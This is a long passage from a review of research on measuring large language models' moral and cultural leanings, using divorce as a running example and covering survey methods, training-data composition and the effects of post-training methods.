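A model can also consistently resemble one group because it is answering at random. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave questions from an American census survey to 43 models. When they randomised the order of the options, the answers became closer to random, and the models seemed to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Random answers on the justifiability scale would average 5.5, so a model that answered the divorce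 question at random would, judged by averages, most resemble Latin Americans, whose average is 5.2.

Inconsistent answers can still be close together. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put World Values Survey questions to models in eight ways, and 56.3 percent of the questions got inconsistent answers, but for 95.5 percent of them, more than half the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. This is reassuring on a ten-point scale, where a move from 7 to 8 is minor, but it means less on a four-point scale, where an option and its neighbours can cover three of the four choices.

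*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models, with more than 1.3 million answers from ten models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Its 20 moral dilemmas include sacrificing one person to save others and assisted dying, but not divorce. Yes-or-no questions worked badly. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such a strong bias towards the word "no" that it tended to give that answer both when asked if it approved of an action and when asked if it opposed it. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed free of this problem, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured whichever option affirmed the proposition.

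Ratings worked much better than yes-or-no answers. Huang used scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, ran each in both directions and varied the wording. Ratings from equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while some distortions in the yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. The ratings also agreed closely with decisions the models stated in free text, with a median correlation of 0.87. Models can therefore have a moral lean that also appears when they answer without a scale. But no user was arguing for one side in these tests, and the lottery experiment suggests that a user can make a large difference.

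### Refusals as missing data

Röttger and colleagues could run their rewording test only on models that usually picked an option, which excluded GPT-4. Refusals also leave gaps in a single model's results. If a model rates tax cheating and theft but declines to rate divorce and abortion, its average covers only the questions it answered, and the missing ones may be those on which countries differ most.

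Refusals can also make the average answer to a single question very uncertain. Suppose a researcher asks about divorce 100 times and gets 60 ratings that average 8, along with 40 refusals. If every refusal stood for a 1, the full average would be (60 × 8 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 5.2, which matches Latin America's average. If every refusal stood for a 10, it would be 8.8, which is higher than any region's average.

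This calculation assumes that a refusal hides a rating, as it might for a shy survey respondent, but a model may have no underlying rating. It might only ever answer users with "People disagree about this," in which case the refusal rate is itself a finding about the model's verdict.

Researchers often prevent or discard refusals, so their results don't show how common refusals are. Libovický dropped or reworded questions that the models would probably have refused to answer. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again, which is reasonable for reports of national opinion but would hide a reluctance to give a verdict. In one survey of Chinese and American models, five refused to answer some questions. Daryani and colleagues also note that gaps in the human data cluster around politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

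### A worked example on divorce

Suppose a researcher asks each of three models to rate how justifiable divorce is, 50 times on the usual scale of 1 to 10 and 50 times on a reversed scale, where 10 means never justifiable. The researcher subtracts each reversed rating from 11 to make the two sets comparable. Users with unhappy marriages, half inclined to leave and half to stay, then ask each model for advice, and the researcher counts the replies that treat divorce as morally permissible. All the figures are invented.

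| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the usual scale | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Average on the reversed scale | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Reversed average, converted | 8.2 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Treats divorce as permissible, user inclined to leave | 48 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Treats divorce as permissible, user inclined to stay | 47 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

All three models look equally permissive on the usual scale. Model A has a stable lean, because it expresses the same view when the scale is reversed and its advice matches that view whichever way the user is inclined. Model B gives a number near 8 whatever the number means. Averaging its two results gives 5.6, which resembles a Latin American rating, although neither result was close to that. Model C's ratings are reliable, but its advice changes to match the user's inclination, so the ratings do not predict what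 it will tell someone who hopes to save a marriage.

If the answers were just noise, ratings would scatter widely from one run to the next on both scales, unlike in any of these cases. How much variation is acceptable depends on the claim. To show that a model is closer to Europe and North America than to Latin America, a researcher has to distinguish 6.5 from 5.2, so a full-point difference between the two scales would be too large.

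The advice count ignores whether the model recommends divorce, because a model that rates divorce as entirely justifiable may still suggest counselling first, as many people who accept divorce would.

### Minimum checks for a claim of bias

Anyone who claims that a model is biased about divorce should at least:

- repeat the question in several wordings, including the opposite statement, and reverse the scale or the order of the options (*QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates many such changes);
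- offer a neutral option if the people in the survey had one;
- check that the shifts between formats are smaller than the gap between the populations in the claim;
- work out which population random answers would resemble;
- publish the refusals for each question and calculate how far they could move the result;
- compare the ratings with free-text advice to users on both sides of the decision;
- limit the conclusion to the models and uses tested, as Röttger and colleagues recommend, and register the plan before running the tests, as Khan and colleagues advise.

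## Whether the training text explains the verdict

The usual explanation for a model's cultural leanings is the text it learned from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives a typical version: the 2026 paper states that training on mostly English text can skew models towards WEIRD values. Applied to divorce, the explanation becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Training text comes mostly from a few languages and populations.
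2. On divorce, that text is more accepting than world opinion.
3. Pretraining makes a model reproduce the balance of views in its text.
4. A model's verdict on divorce therefore reflects the cultural background of its text.

To show that training text explains a model's verdict on divorce, researchers need to know both which languages the text is in and what it says about divorce. They have counted the languages quite carefully but have hardly begun to measure what the text says.

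### Languages in the training text

Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that collects billions of web pages about once a month. GPT-3 and many open models were trained on filtered versions of it. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of Common Crawl's pages were mainly in English and 5 percent mainly in Chinese.

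Filtering changes these shares a good deal. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) compares four open training sets, in which the English share of tokens ranges from 35 percent in an earlier version of the HPLT collection to 78 percent in Hugging Face's FineWeb. The new version of HPLT is 55 percent English. Part of the rise from 35 percent may come from how the team removed duplicates. For most languages they removed near-identical pages across the whole collection, but for English, Russian and Chinese they did so only within each crawl, which leaves more repeats.

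The text in other languages is also spread unevenly over the world. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, lists the languages of FineWeb-2, the non-English companion to FineWeb. Russian has the largest share of the documents, at 13.3 percent, followed by Mandarin at 12.7 percent. German, French, Italian, Polish, Dutch and Czech together account for 29 percent. Standard Arabic has 1.3 percent, slightly less than Czech.

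A crawl is also a poor guide to the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that 20 percent of all web pages are in English and 19 percent in Chinese. On the most visited sites, the Chinese share drops below 3 percent. If the estimate is right, Chinese is scarce in training sets much more because of what crawlers collect than because of how much is written in Chinese.

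Much of the Chinese text that Common Crawl collects is useless as evidence of anyone's opinions. Zhang and colleagues sampled one crawl a year from 2021 to 2026 and classified the common strings of three or more Chinese characters. Adult content accounted for 69 percent of these strings' occurrences in 2026. Junk of all kinds accounted for 80 percent, up from 35 percent in 2024. The junk share is below 1 percent in several curated Chinese training sets. A developer who filters well therefore keeps far less Chinese web text than the size of the crawl suggests, and the views in the training text depend on the filter and on any books and encyclopedias the developer adds.

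Developers also choose how much text to include in each language. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a training mix for a trillion-parameter model in which only 4 percent of the text is in languages other than Chinese and English. The model's developers found that low-quality text in some other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could noticeably hurt its results on English and Chinese tests, which gives a company a practical reason to leave such text out.

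A few languages do dominate, then, but no single figure describes every model, and most companies behind the leading chatbots keep their mix secret.

### Who wrote the text

We can't tell from a page's language which population its writer belongs to. People write in English in India, Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines as well as in the United States, and a web address often doesn't show where a page comes from. Common Crawl notes that it cannot assign domains such as .com and .net to a region, and generic domains supplied 55 percent of the addresses in one of its 2025 crawls. Ramezani and Xu were similarly unsure who wrote the text behind their models' scores.

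Text in a language can come from people who don't speak it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from one sample of 155 million English documents. For many of the smaller European languages, this is the largest open training set. A model could learn one of those languages from millions of fluent translated pages, along with any views about marriage in the English originals.

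Religious text raises a similar problem in smaller languages. Oepen and colleagues found that Bible sites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 of their language collections, particularly African ones. The Gospels contain some of the best-known condemnations of divorce, so a model might learn a severe view of divorce in such a language regardless of what its speakers think today.

Text that a society writes also differs from text about that society. An article on divorce in Kenya could come from a Nairobi newspaper, an American church newsletter or a British law firm, and a model would learn something different about Kenyans from each. This difference matters most for reports of a society's views, since a verdict can draw on any passage about divorce, including the many that mention no country.

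Pew counts each respondent once, but a training set gives most weight to whoever publishes most, even when all the text comes from a society's own members. According to Oepen and colleagues, news reports tend to be the most common kind of page, but in the larger European languages, pages that describe something in order to sell it are often at least as common. For divorce, the sellers are presumably lawyers and mediators. Their pages rarely call divorce right or wrong, but a model trained on thousands of them could come to treat it as ordinary. The training text leaves out the views of people who disapprove of divorce but have no reason to write about it.

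### What the text says about divorce

No one seems to have published an audit of how training text judges divorce, or of whether models' verdicts follow those judgments. People infer that the text is more accepting of divorce than world opinion is, based on who is likely to have written it. In surveys, Americans condemn divorce more often than Japanese people do, which weakens that inference. If English text mirrored American opinion and Japanese text mirrored Japanese opinion, the English text would be more disapproving, though still far more accepting than text that mirrored opinion in India or Nigeria.

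To settle the matter, someone would have to collect passages about divorce from a training set and sort them by whether they accept divorce, condemn it or take no side. They could then compare the balance with survey answers and with the verdicts of a model trained on that text.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the political leaning of the text used to train three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. This text is public and mostly English, and it overlaps little between families. The researchers sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining set and used two other language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95 percent were labelled neutral. Among the rest, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning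 one.

The researchers also measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and "liberal society", which is probably the closest to divorce. The stance of the text on an issue is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance would be 0.5. To find the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version. Across the eight issues, the stances of the text and the models had a correlation of 0.88, and the relation was already present in most of the base models.

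This is the best evidence that views in the text carry over to the model. However, the stances in the training sets were very similar, so the correlation comes mainly from differences between issues. It shows that the models tended to favour the policies that their text favoured, but not that a model trained on different text would have given different answers, which the cultural argument depends on. The correlation is also based on only eight issues, and it would not reveal whether a model was uniformly more favourable than its text.

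### From the text to the model's answers

There is good theoretical reason to expect a base model to pick up the balance of views in its training text. Suppose that 60 percent of the sentences beginning "Getting a divorce is" end in approval and 40 percent end in condemnation. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities for those endings towards 60 and 40 percent. But if the model always gives its most probable reply, every reply will be favorable. The balance can also change with the wording, because a question phrased like a survey item resembles different training pages than one phrased like a sermon does.

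Testing this on opinions is hard, so researchers have mostly studied things they can count. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is searchable. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would probably eat or wear, 300 times for each culture and topic.

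For every food or garment, they then looked for documents that could have taught the model to connect it with the culture. A document counted if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all the others combined, with the item no more than 2,048 tokens away. If it mentioned the culture somewhat less often, but at least half as often as the others combined, the item had to be within two sentences. The researchers divided the number of such documents by the number that mentioned the item at all:

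contribution score = documents that link the item to the culture / all documents that mention the item

They classed an item as memorised for a culture if its score there was far above its scores for other cultures.

The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items the model had memorised for it (rank correlation 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). It had memorised no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. But memorised items made up only 4 percent of the answers about food and less than 1 percent of those about clothing, while generic items, such as chicken and T-shirts, made up 79 and 91 percent respectively. Nearly all of the generic garments were at least a thousand times as common in the training text as the memorised ones. The model's answers also included items from better-documented cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans.

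Something similar could happen with divorce. A model trained on little text about Malawi might describe Malawians' views blandly, or give an answer that fits a neighbouring country. That would be a mistake in a report or a role answer, though, and the study is less relevant to a verdict, for which the user names no culture. Its method also works better for objects than for opinions. A model can learn that miso soup is Japanese from the many documents that mention both the soup and Japan, but a document that mentions both Kenya and divorce might defend divorce, condemn it or only report a celebrity's separation.

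Even for things like foods and places, frequency in the training text doesn't fully explain the bias. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compiled 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other items from Arab and Western cultures, in both Arabic and English. In one test, models had to pick out the name from a short text. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 81 percent of Arab place names and 96 percent of Western ones. In English, it found about 99 percent of the Arab names and nearly all of the Western ones.

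The models did worse on Arab names that occurred more than a million times in a large collection of Arabic web text than on less common ones. Naous and Xu used this collection because most of the models' own training text is secret. If a shortage of Arab content had caused the gap, the most common Arab names should have been the easiest to find. Many of these names are also everyday words, such as makloube, a dish whose name also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. The largest models scored about 70 percent on common Arab place names with another meaning and close to 90 percent on those without one.

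Words from other languages also caused problems, because Persian, Urdu and several others share the Arabic script. The Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worst on names they processed as a single token, especially if the token was also an ordinary word. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies had the most difficulty. Very rare names were hard too, so frequency still had some effect. But a researcher who saw only the scores could easily have blamed the whole gap on a lack of Arab content.

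Naous and Xu did not test moral views, so it is unclear how much of this applies to moral questions. The usual Arabic word for divorce, *talaq*, is also the legal term for a husband's repudiation of his wife, so a model's answer in Arabic might partly concern that narrower practice. This could help explain why a verdict changes between languages, but not why a model would lean the same way in all of them.

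*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced moral answers by searching the training text for passages that matched more than 26,000 responses in six languages. Only about 3 percent of the wording overlapped exactly, so the models were rarely copying their training text word for word. Searching for a verdict's exact words is therefore unlikely to reveal where the verdict came from. The training text could still explain the verdict, because a model can pick up a bias from millions of sentences without repeating any of them.

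### American answers from Chinese models

Comparing models from different countries also tests the argument. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models 19 justifiability questions from the World Values Survey, including the one on divorce. They also used a questionnaire with 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The models answered each item 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. In the main comparison the prompt named no nationality, so the answers were verdicts. The researchers compared the verdicts on the World Values Survey questions with the answers of 2,357 Americans and 2,808 Chinese people.

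They first standardised each person's and each model's 19 ratings, so that only the pattern mattered and not overall leniency. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the patterns, which is 1 when two patterns match and −1 when they are opposite. They compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans with the answers in English.

On World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. The gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so the developer's country changed it by only 0.03. Haslett and colleagues report that all 20 models answered more like Americans, but the figures above come from 15 of them. The other five, three American and two Chinese, refused at least one question every time it was asked, such as the one on abortion.

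Questioning a model in Chinese, or telling it that it was Chinese, helped only a little. Matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised the similarity by 0.042, and matching the stated nationality raised it by 0.038.

The other questionnaire gave a similar result, with no significant difference between American and Chinese models when the prompt named no nationality. But it is a weaker test, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' answers leaned towards Americans much more strongly than those averages did.

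To find out which questions mattered most, Haslett and colleagues removed them one at a time and recalculated the similarities. With all 19 questions, the gap in this analysis was 0.278. The table shows how much it shrank without each of six questions.

| Question removed | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 |
| Corporal punishment | 0.025 |
| Casual sex | 0.019 |
| Claiming government benefits illicitly | 0.018 |
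| Abortion | 0.008 |
| Divorce | 0.007 |

Divorce contributes to the gap because the Chinese respondents rated it as less justifiable than the Americans did, and the models were closer to the Americans. But without the divorce question, the gap would have been 0.271, and the models would have looked almost as American. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about any model's verdict on divorce.

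A comparison of two countries also can't show that the models' values are specifically American. A model that answered like Swedes might well be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) had already compared OpenAI's GPT models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, a much wider group than Americans.

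Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, extended the comparison to five American and five Chinese models, 20 countries and 20 languages. They collected role answers to a questionnaire that does not cover divorce, so their results bear only indirectly on verdicts about it. Because the models tended to give every country middling scores, a country with average values could look well represented by luck. The researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

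deviation ratio = country's distance from the average of all countries / model's error for that country

A high ratio means the model described an unusual country accurately. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13. China scored 0.87 and Bangladesh came last with 0.59. The Chinese models represented American values better than the American models did.

Sukiennik and colleagues also found that countries with more web content in their main language had higher ratios. This gives only limited support to the training-text argument, because they counted all English content as American, whoever wrote it. The United States was also far ahead of every other country on both measures, and one outlier can produce a strong correlation on its own. National income was strongly related to the ratios too, so the correlation with web content may reflect wealth, or something associated with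 it, rather than the amount of text.

Some comparisons have found Chinese and American models alike, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that two Chinese models expressed collectivist values and two American models expressed individualist ones. Haslett and colleagues point out, however, that the study's only human participants were 30 Chinese university students.

### Shared text, shared training or copying

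Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why the Chinese models answered as they did, because the companies don't disclose their training data. Developers in both countries may rely on the same web text. About half of that text is in English, by the estimate they cite, and a Chinese company that wants as much text as possible will probably use a lot of the English portion. The cultural background of the text could then strongly affect a model's answers even though the developer's nationality hardly affects them.

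Similar post-training may also make the models resemble each other. Companies commonly reward assistants for being harmless, and avoiding harm is central to what the moral questionnaire calls care. The Americans and the models both gave care their highest ratings, while the Chinese respondents rated it about average. Haslett and colleagues doubt that rewarding harmlessness also explains the World Values Survey results. A rule against causing harm would not obviously make a model more accepting of divorce or casual sex, unless the people applying the rule already thought both were harmless.

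Another explanation is that some Chinese models were trained on the replies of stronger American ones. This method is cheap and effective, and the new model may take on the older one's values along with its skills. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this with OpenAI's models, and some users have seen DeepSeek's chatbot identify itself as GPT-4. Copying would explain why the models are alike, but not where the original model's values came from. It would also mean that 20 models provide fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

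Researchers could separate these explanations by training two small models from scratch on the same text, except that one set would keep mostly passages that accept divorce and the other mostly passages that condemn it. If the base models then gave different verdicts, the text would have caused the difference. Giving both models identical post-training would show how much of the difference remained. Neither model would need another chatbot's output, so copying could play no part. The experiment would require modest computing by the standards of the field. To compare training sets, Oepen and colleagues trained models with about two billion parameters from scratch, using around 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time for each.

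## What post-training adds

Two models that learned from the same web text can still give different answers about divorce, because developers train them further before release. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but much of it pairs questions with the answers an assistant should give, so it directly affects what the model says when a user asks for its view.

### How each kind of training could change a verdict

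Example answers have the most direct effect. If the examples include the question "Is it wrong to get a divorce?" with a reply that it depends on the couple, training makes that reply more probable, along with similar replies to similar questions. A model trained on thousands of replies that avoid taking sides on immigration may also avoid taking sides on divorce.

Other models often write the replies used in post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, which an older OpenAI model generated from 175 that people had written. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, so training on it teaches a new model to answer as GPT-3.5 did.

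In preference training, a rater might choose between a reply that tells a user divorce is nothing to be ashamed of and one that urges reconciliation. If raters usually choose the first, training makes similar replies more likely, even if the raters chose it only because they thought it was better written. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, people judged which reply was more helpful or harmless. In UltraFeedback, another popular set, an AI model rated replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions.

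Developers can use the same comparisons in several ways:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model on the comparisons. It then makes replies that score well more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference.
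- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and mostly stops pushing once the chosen reply is ahead by a set margin.

Training on rewards can also work without comparisons. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to one question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every reply calls divorce acceptable and gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. Nobody can check a moral judgement about divorce the way they can check arithmetic, so the score has to come from a rater, a reward model or a written rule. Some developers publish their rules for contested questions.

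### When the lean appears

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through post-training. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics including abortion, immigration and family relationships. GPT-4o classified the replies as supporting, neutral or opposing, and its labels matched the researchers' own for 92 of 100 sampled replies.

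The models' stances changed early in training on example answers, and the direction depended on the examples. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral share by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supporting share by 0.15. These changes matched the examples, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. WildChat's neutral answers were mostly evasive. In a sample of 500 neutral conversations, 62 percent resembled refusals and the rest gave a balanced discussion.

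Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of later preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF as minimal or absent, which fits most of their results but not all. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The models' stances usually changed little because the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets generally took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style.

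To test this explanation, the researchers made a preference set with a deliberately wide gap in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained models once with the supporting replies marked as preferred and once with the opposing replies marked as preferred. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in the smallest Llama model, which had already been trained on WildChat.

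| Topic | Preferred replies | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Supporting | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposing | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Family and relationships | Supporting | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Family and relationships | Opposing | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.01 |

On abortion, DPO could turn a mostly neutral model into one that consistently took either side. The family topic is the closest to divorce, which has no separate results. Supporting replies on this topic favoured inclusive and non-traditional relationships, and opposing replies favoured traditional family structures. DPO had a much smaller effect here. Training on the traditional side reduced the share of neutral replies by 0.38, but it also raised the share of replies on the non-traditional side by 0.18. The model therefore took a side more often, but the training had little influence on which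 side it took.

PPO hardly changed this model, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for departing from the starting point. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because when they started from the Llama model trained on Alpaca, PPO raised the traditional share on family questions by 0.25 and opposition to abortion by 0.35. PPO may also have had little effect here because it learns only from replies the model produces, and a model that nearly always stays neutral rarely produces an opposing reply for the reward model to score highly.

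### Mixing the opinions of two groups

Real training data rarely come from one side. The most controlled study of mixed opinions, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagreed. It compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

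For each pair, the researchers built 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, and the other half only for testing. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways. All five began with training on example answers. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. The researchers normally varied the mix of the two groups' answers only in the last stage and kept it balanced in earlier stages.

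They measured each model's lean with an agreement score:

agreement = n1 / (n1 + n2)

Here n1 is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n2 is the number on which it gives the second group's. A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees with both equally often. The amplification score compares agreement with p, the first group's share of the training examples:

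amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

Suppose that 60 percent of the training examples give the answers of people who accept divorce, and 40 percent give those of people who condemn it. The trained model then answers 100 questions about marriage, matching the accepting group on 76, the condemning group on 19 and neither on 5. Its agreement with the accepting group is 76 / (76 + 19) = 0.80. Subtracting that group's share of the training examples gives an amplification of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

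The table shows amplification for each path, in percentage points, when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Each figure is an average over the nine combinations of model and group pair that Liu and colleagues report.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Examples, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Examples, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
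| Examples, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Examples, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

These effects are large, since the highest possible average was 25 points. When 90 percent of the examples already favour one group, for instance, agreement can rise by only 10 points. On questions outside the training set, the negative figures mean that the models leaned towards the majority less than the data did, but they still shifted towards it. A model might therefore become more accepting of divorce without training on the subject, if it trained on other questions that divide the same groups.

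### Why a small majority grows

As with pretraining, a model can learn a mixture of answers accurately and still give only the majority's answer if it always outputs the most probable one. Liu and colleagues recorded the most probable option, so a model that gave the accepting answer a 60 percent probability on every question would have scored 1.0 for agreement.

DPO can add to the effect because it trains the model to prefer one answer to the other, rather than to reproduce how often each appears. The researchers calculated a confidence score that is 0 when the options are equally probable and 1 when the model is certain. With a balanced mixture, confidence was below 0.25 after training on example answers alone, but about 0.7 when DPO followed. GRPO amplified the effect less. The researchers suggest this is because once most sampled replies agree, their scores hardly differ, which leaves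 little signal for training.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities to check that choosing the top answer was not the only cause of amplification. Amplification fell on every path but did not disappear. Some of what remained may come from the measure, because the two groups often had similar opinions. Suppose that 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose the first of two answers. A model that gives that answer a probability of 60 percent, exactly matching a 60–40 training mixture, would again score 1.0 for agreement with Democrats.

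Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then rose roughly in step with the mixture. The study did not test why. One possibility is that, without reasoning, the model settles every question at a single word and gives the more common answer each time. With reasoning, the answer would depend on which argument the model starts to write, and details of the question could lead it to argue for either side. Over many questions, the answers might then divide much as the examples did. The models were no less certain after reasoning, with confidence close to 1. A model trained mostly on one group's opinions also still favoured that group.

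### Removing a lean and passing it on

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove an existing lean with more training. They started with 11 versions of a Llama model that ranged from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. A second round of training on example answers could bring any version to agree equally with both parties, using a mixture with between 40 and 60 percent of the answers from each side. A balanced mixture did much less under DPO, which needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct an extreme lean. When DPO and then GRPO followed the examples, four of the 11 Llama versions never reached equal agreement, whatever the final mixture. Neither did five versions of the Qwen model and eight of the OLMo model.

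Favouring one party early in training also made models harder to sway in conversation. The researchers added a statement to the prompt such as "Most people asked this question answer", followed by the opposing group's choice. In Llama models trained in two stages, this reversed 21 percent of the relevant answers if the model was neutral after both stages, but 2 percent or fewer if it favoured the same party after both. Two models could therefore give the same answer about divorce but differ in how readily they change it when a user objects.

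A model's lean can also pass to other models trained on its answers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one each of common sense, general knowledge and school arithmetic. They then trained smaller student models on these teachers' answers. In every combination of training path, test, group pair and student model, the two teachers' students differed in the same direction as the teachers.

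It is unclear how this happens. A few general-knowledge questions may touch on values, but arithmetic problems do not involve opinions. The students cannot simply have learned to favour certain option numbers, because the arithmetic answers were written solutions. Two of the three students came from different model families than the teacher, so the effect does not require a shared base model. The result strengthens one explanation for the American-like answers of Chinese models, because a company that copied only an American chatbot's solutions to mathematics problems could have passed some of the chatbot's values on to its own model.

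### Leanings in the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it can carry a bias from pretraining into a stage meant to reflect the raters' preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

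In a comparison of ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma version ranked "Love" first. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

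Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. The Llama version came to score "marriages" and "families" more highly, and the Gemma version came to score "choice" more highly. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely close the gap. A third reward model, built on Qwen, preferred relationship words even more strongly than Gemma's, and still differed from the other two after that many comparisons.

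A reward model that favours freedom might give a high score to advice that it is acceptable to leave an unhappy marriage, while one that favours relationships might score advice about repairing it higher. The effect on a finished chatbot's answers is still a guess, because the researchers scored words rather than advice about divorce and did not use these reward models to train assistants.

### Post-training and national opinion

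Other studies compare models with public opinion in different countries before and after post-training, but they don't control whose opinions the training data contained. The earliest, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), found that preference training raised models' agreement with American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. This need not contradict the small effects that Bhatia and colleagues found, because a model can stay on the same side of an issue while its probabilities move closer to one country's survey results.

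In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model through each stage of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The model answered World Values Survey questions in the role of individual respondents from 12 countries, and Ziaei divided the spread of its answers by the spread of the respondents' real answers. The ratio fell from 1.22 in the base model to 0.59 after training on example answers, with little gain in accuracy, and later stages barely changed it. The base model's ratio was about the same for WEIRD countries and the rest, but after training on example answers it was 0.81 for WEIRD countries and 0.43 for the others. Some of the base model's spread may have been random error, but the gap between the two groups of countries appeared during post-training. The test questions did not include divorce, and the answers a model gives in a role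 may change without any change in its own verdict.

Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases in which cultural norms conflict with personal preferences, as they can when someone wants a divorce that their community would condemn. Instruction tuning made Llama more likely to allow the personal preference, and Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to follow the norm.

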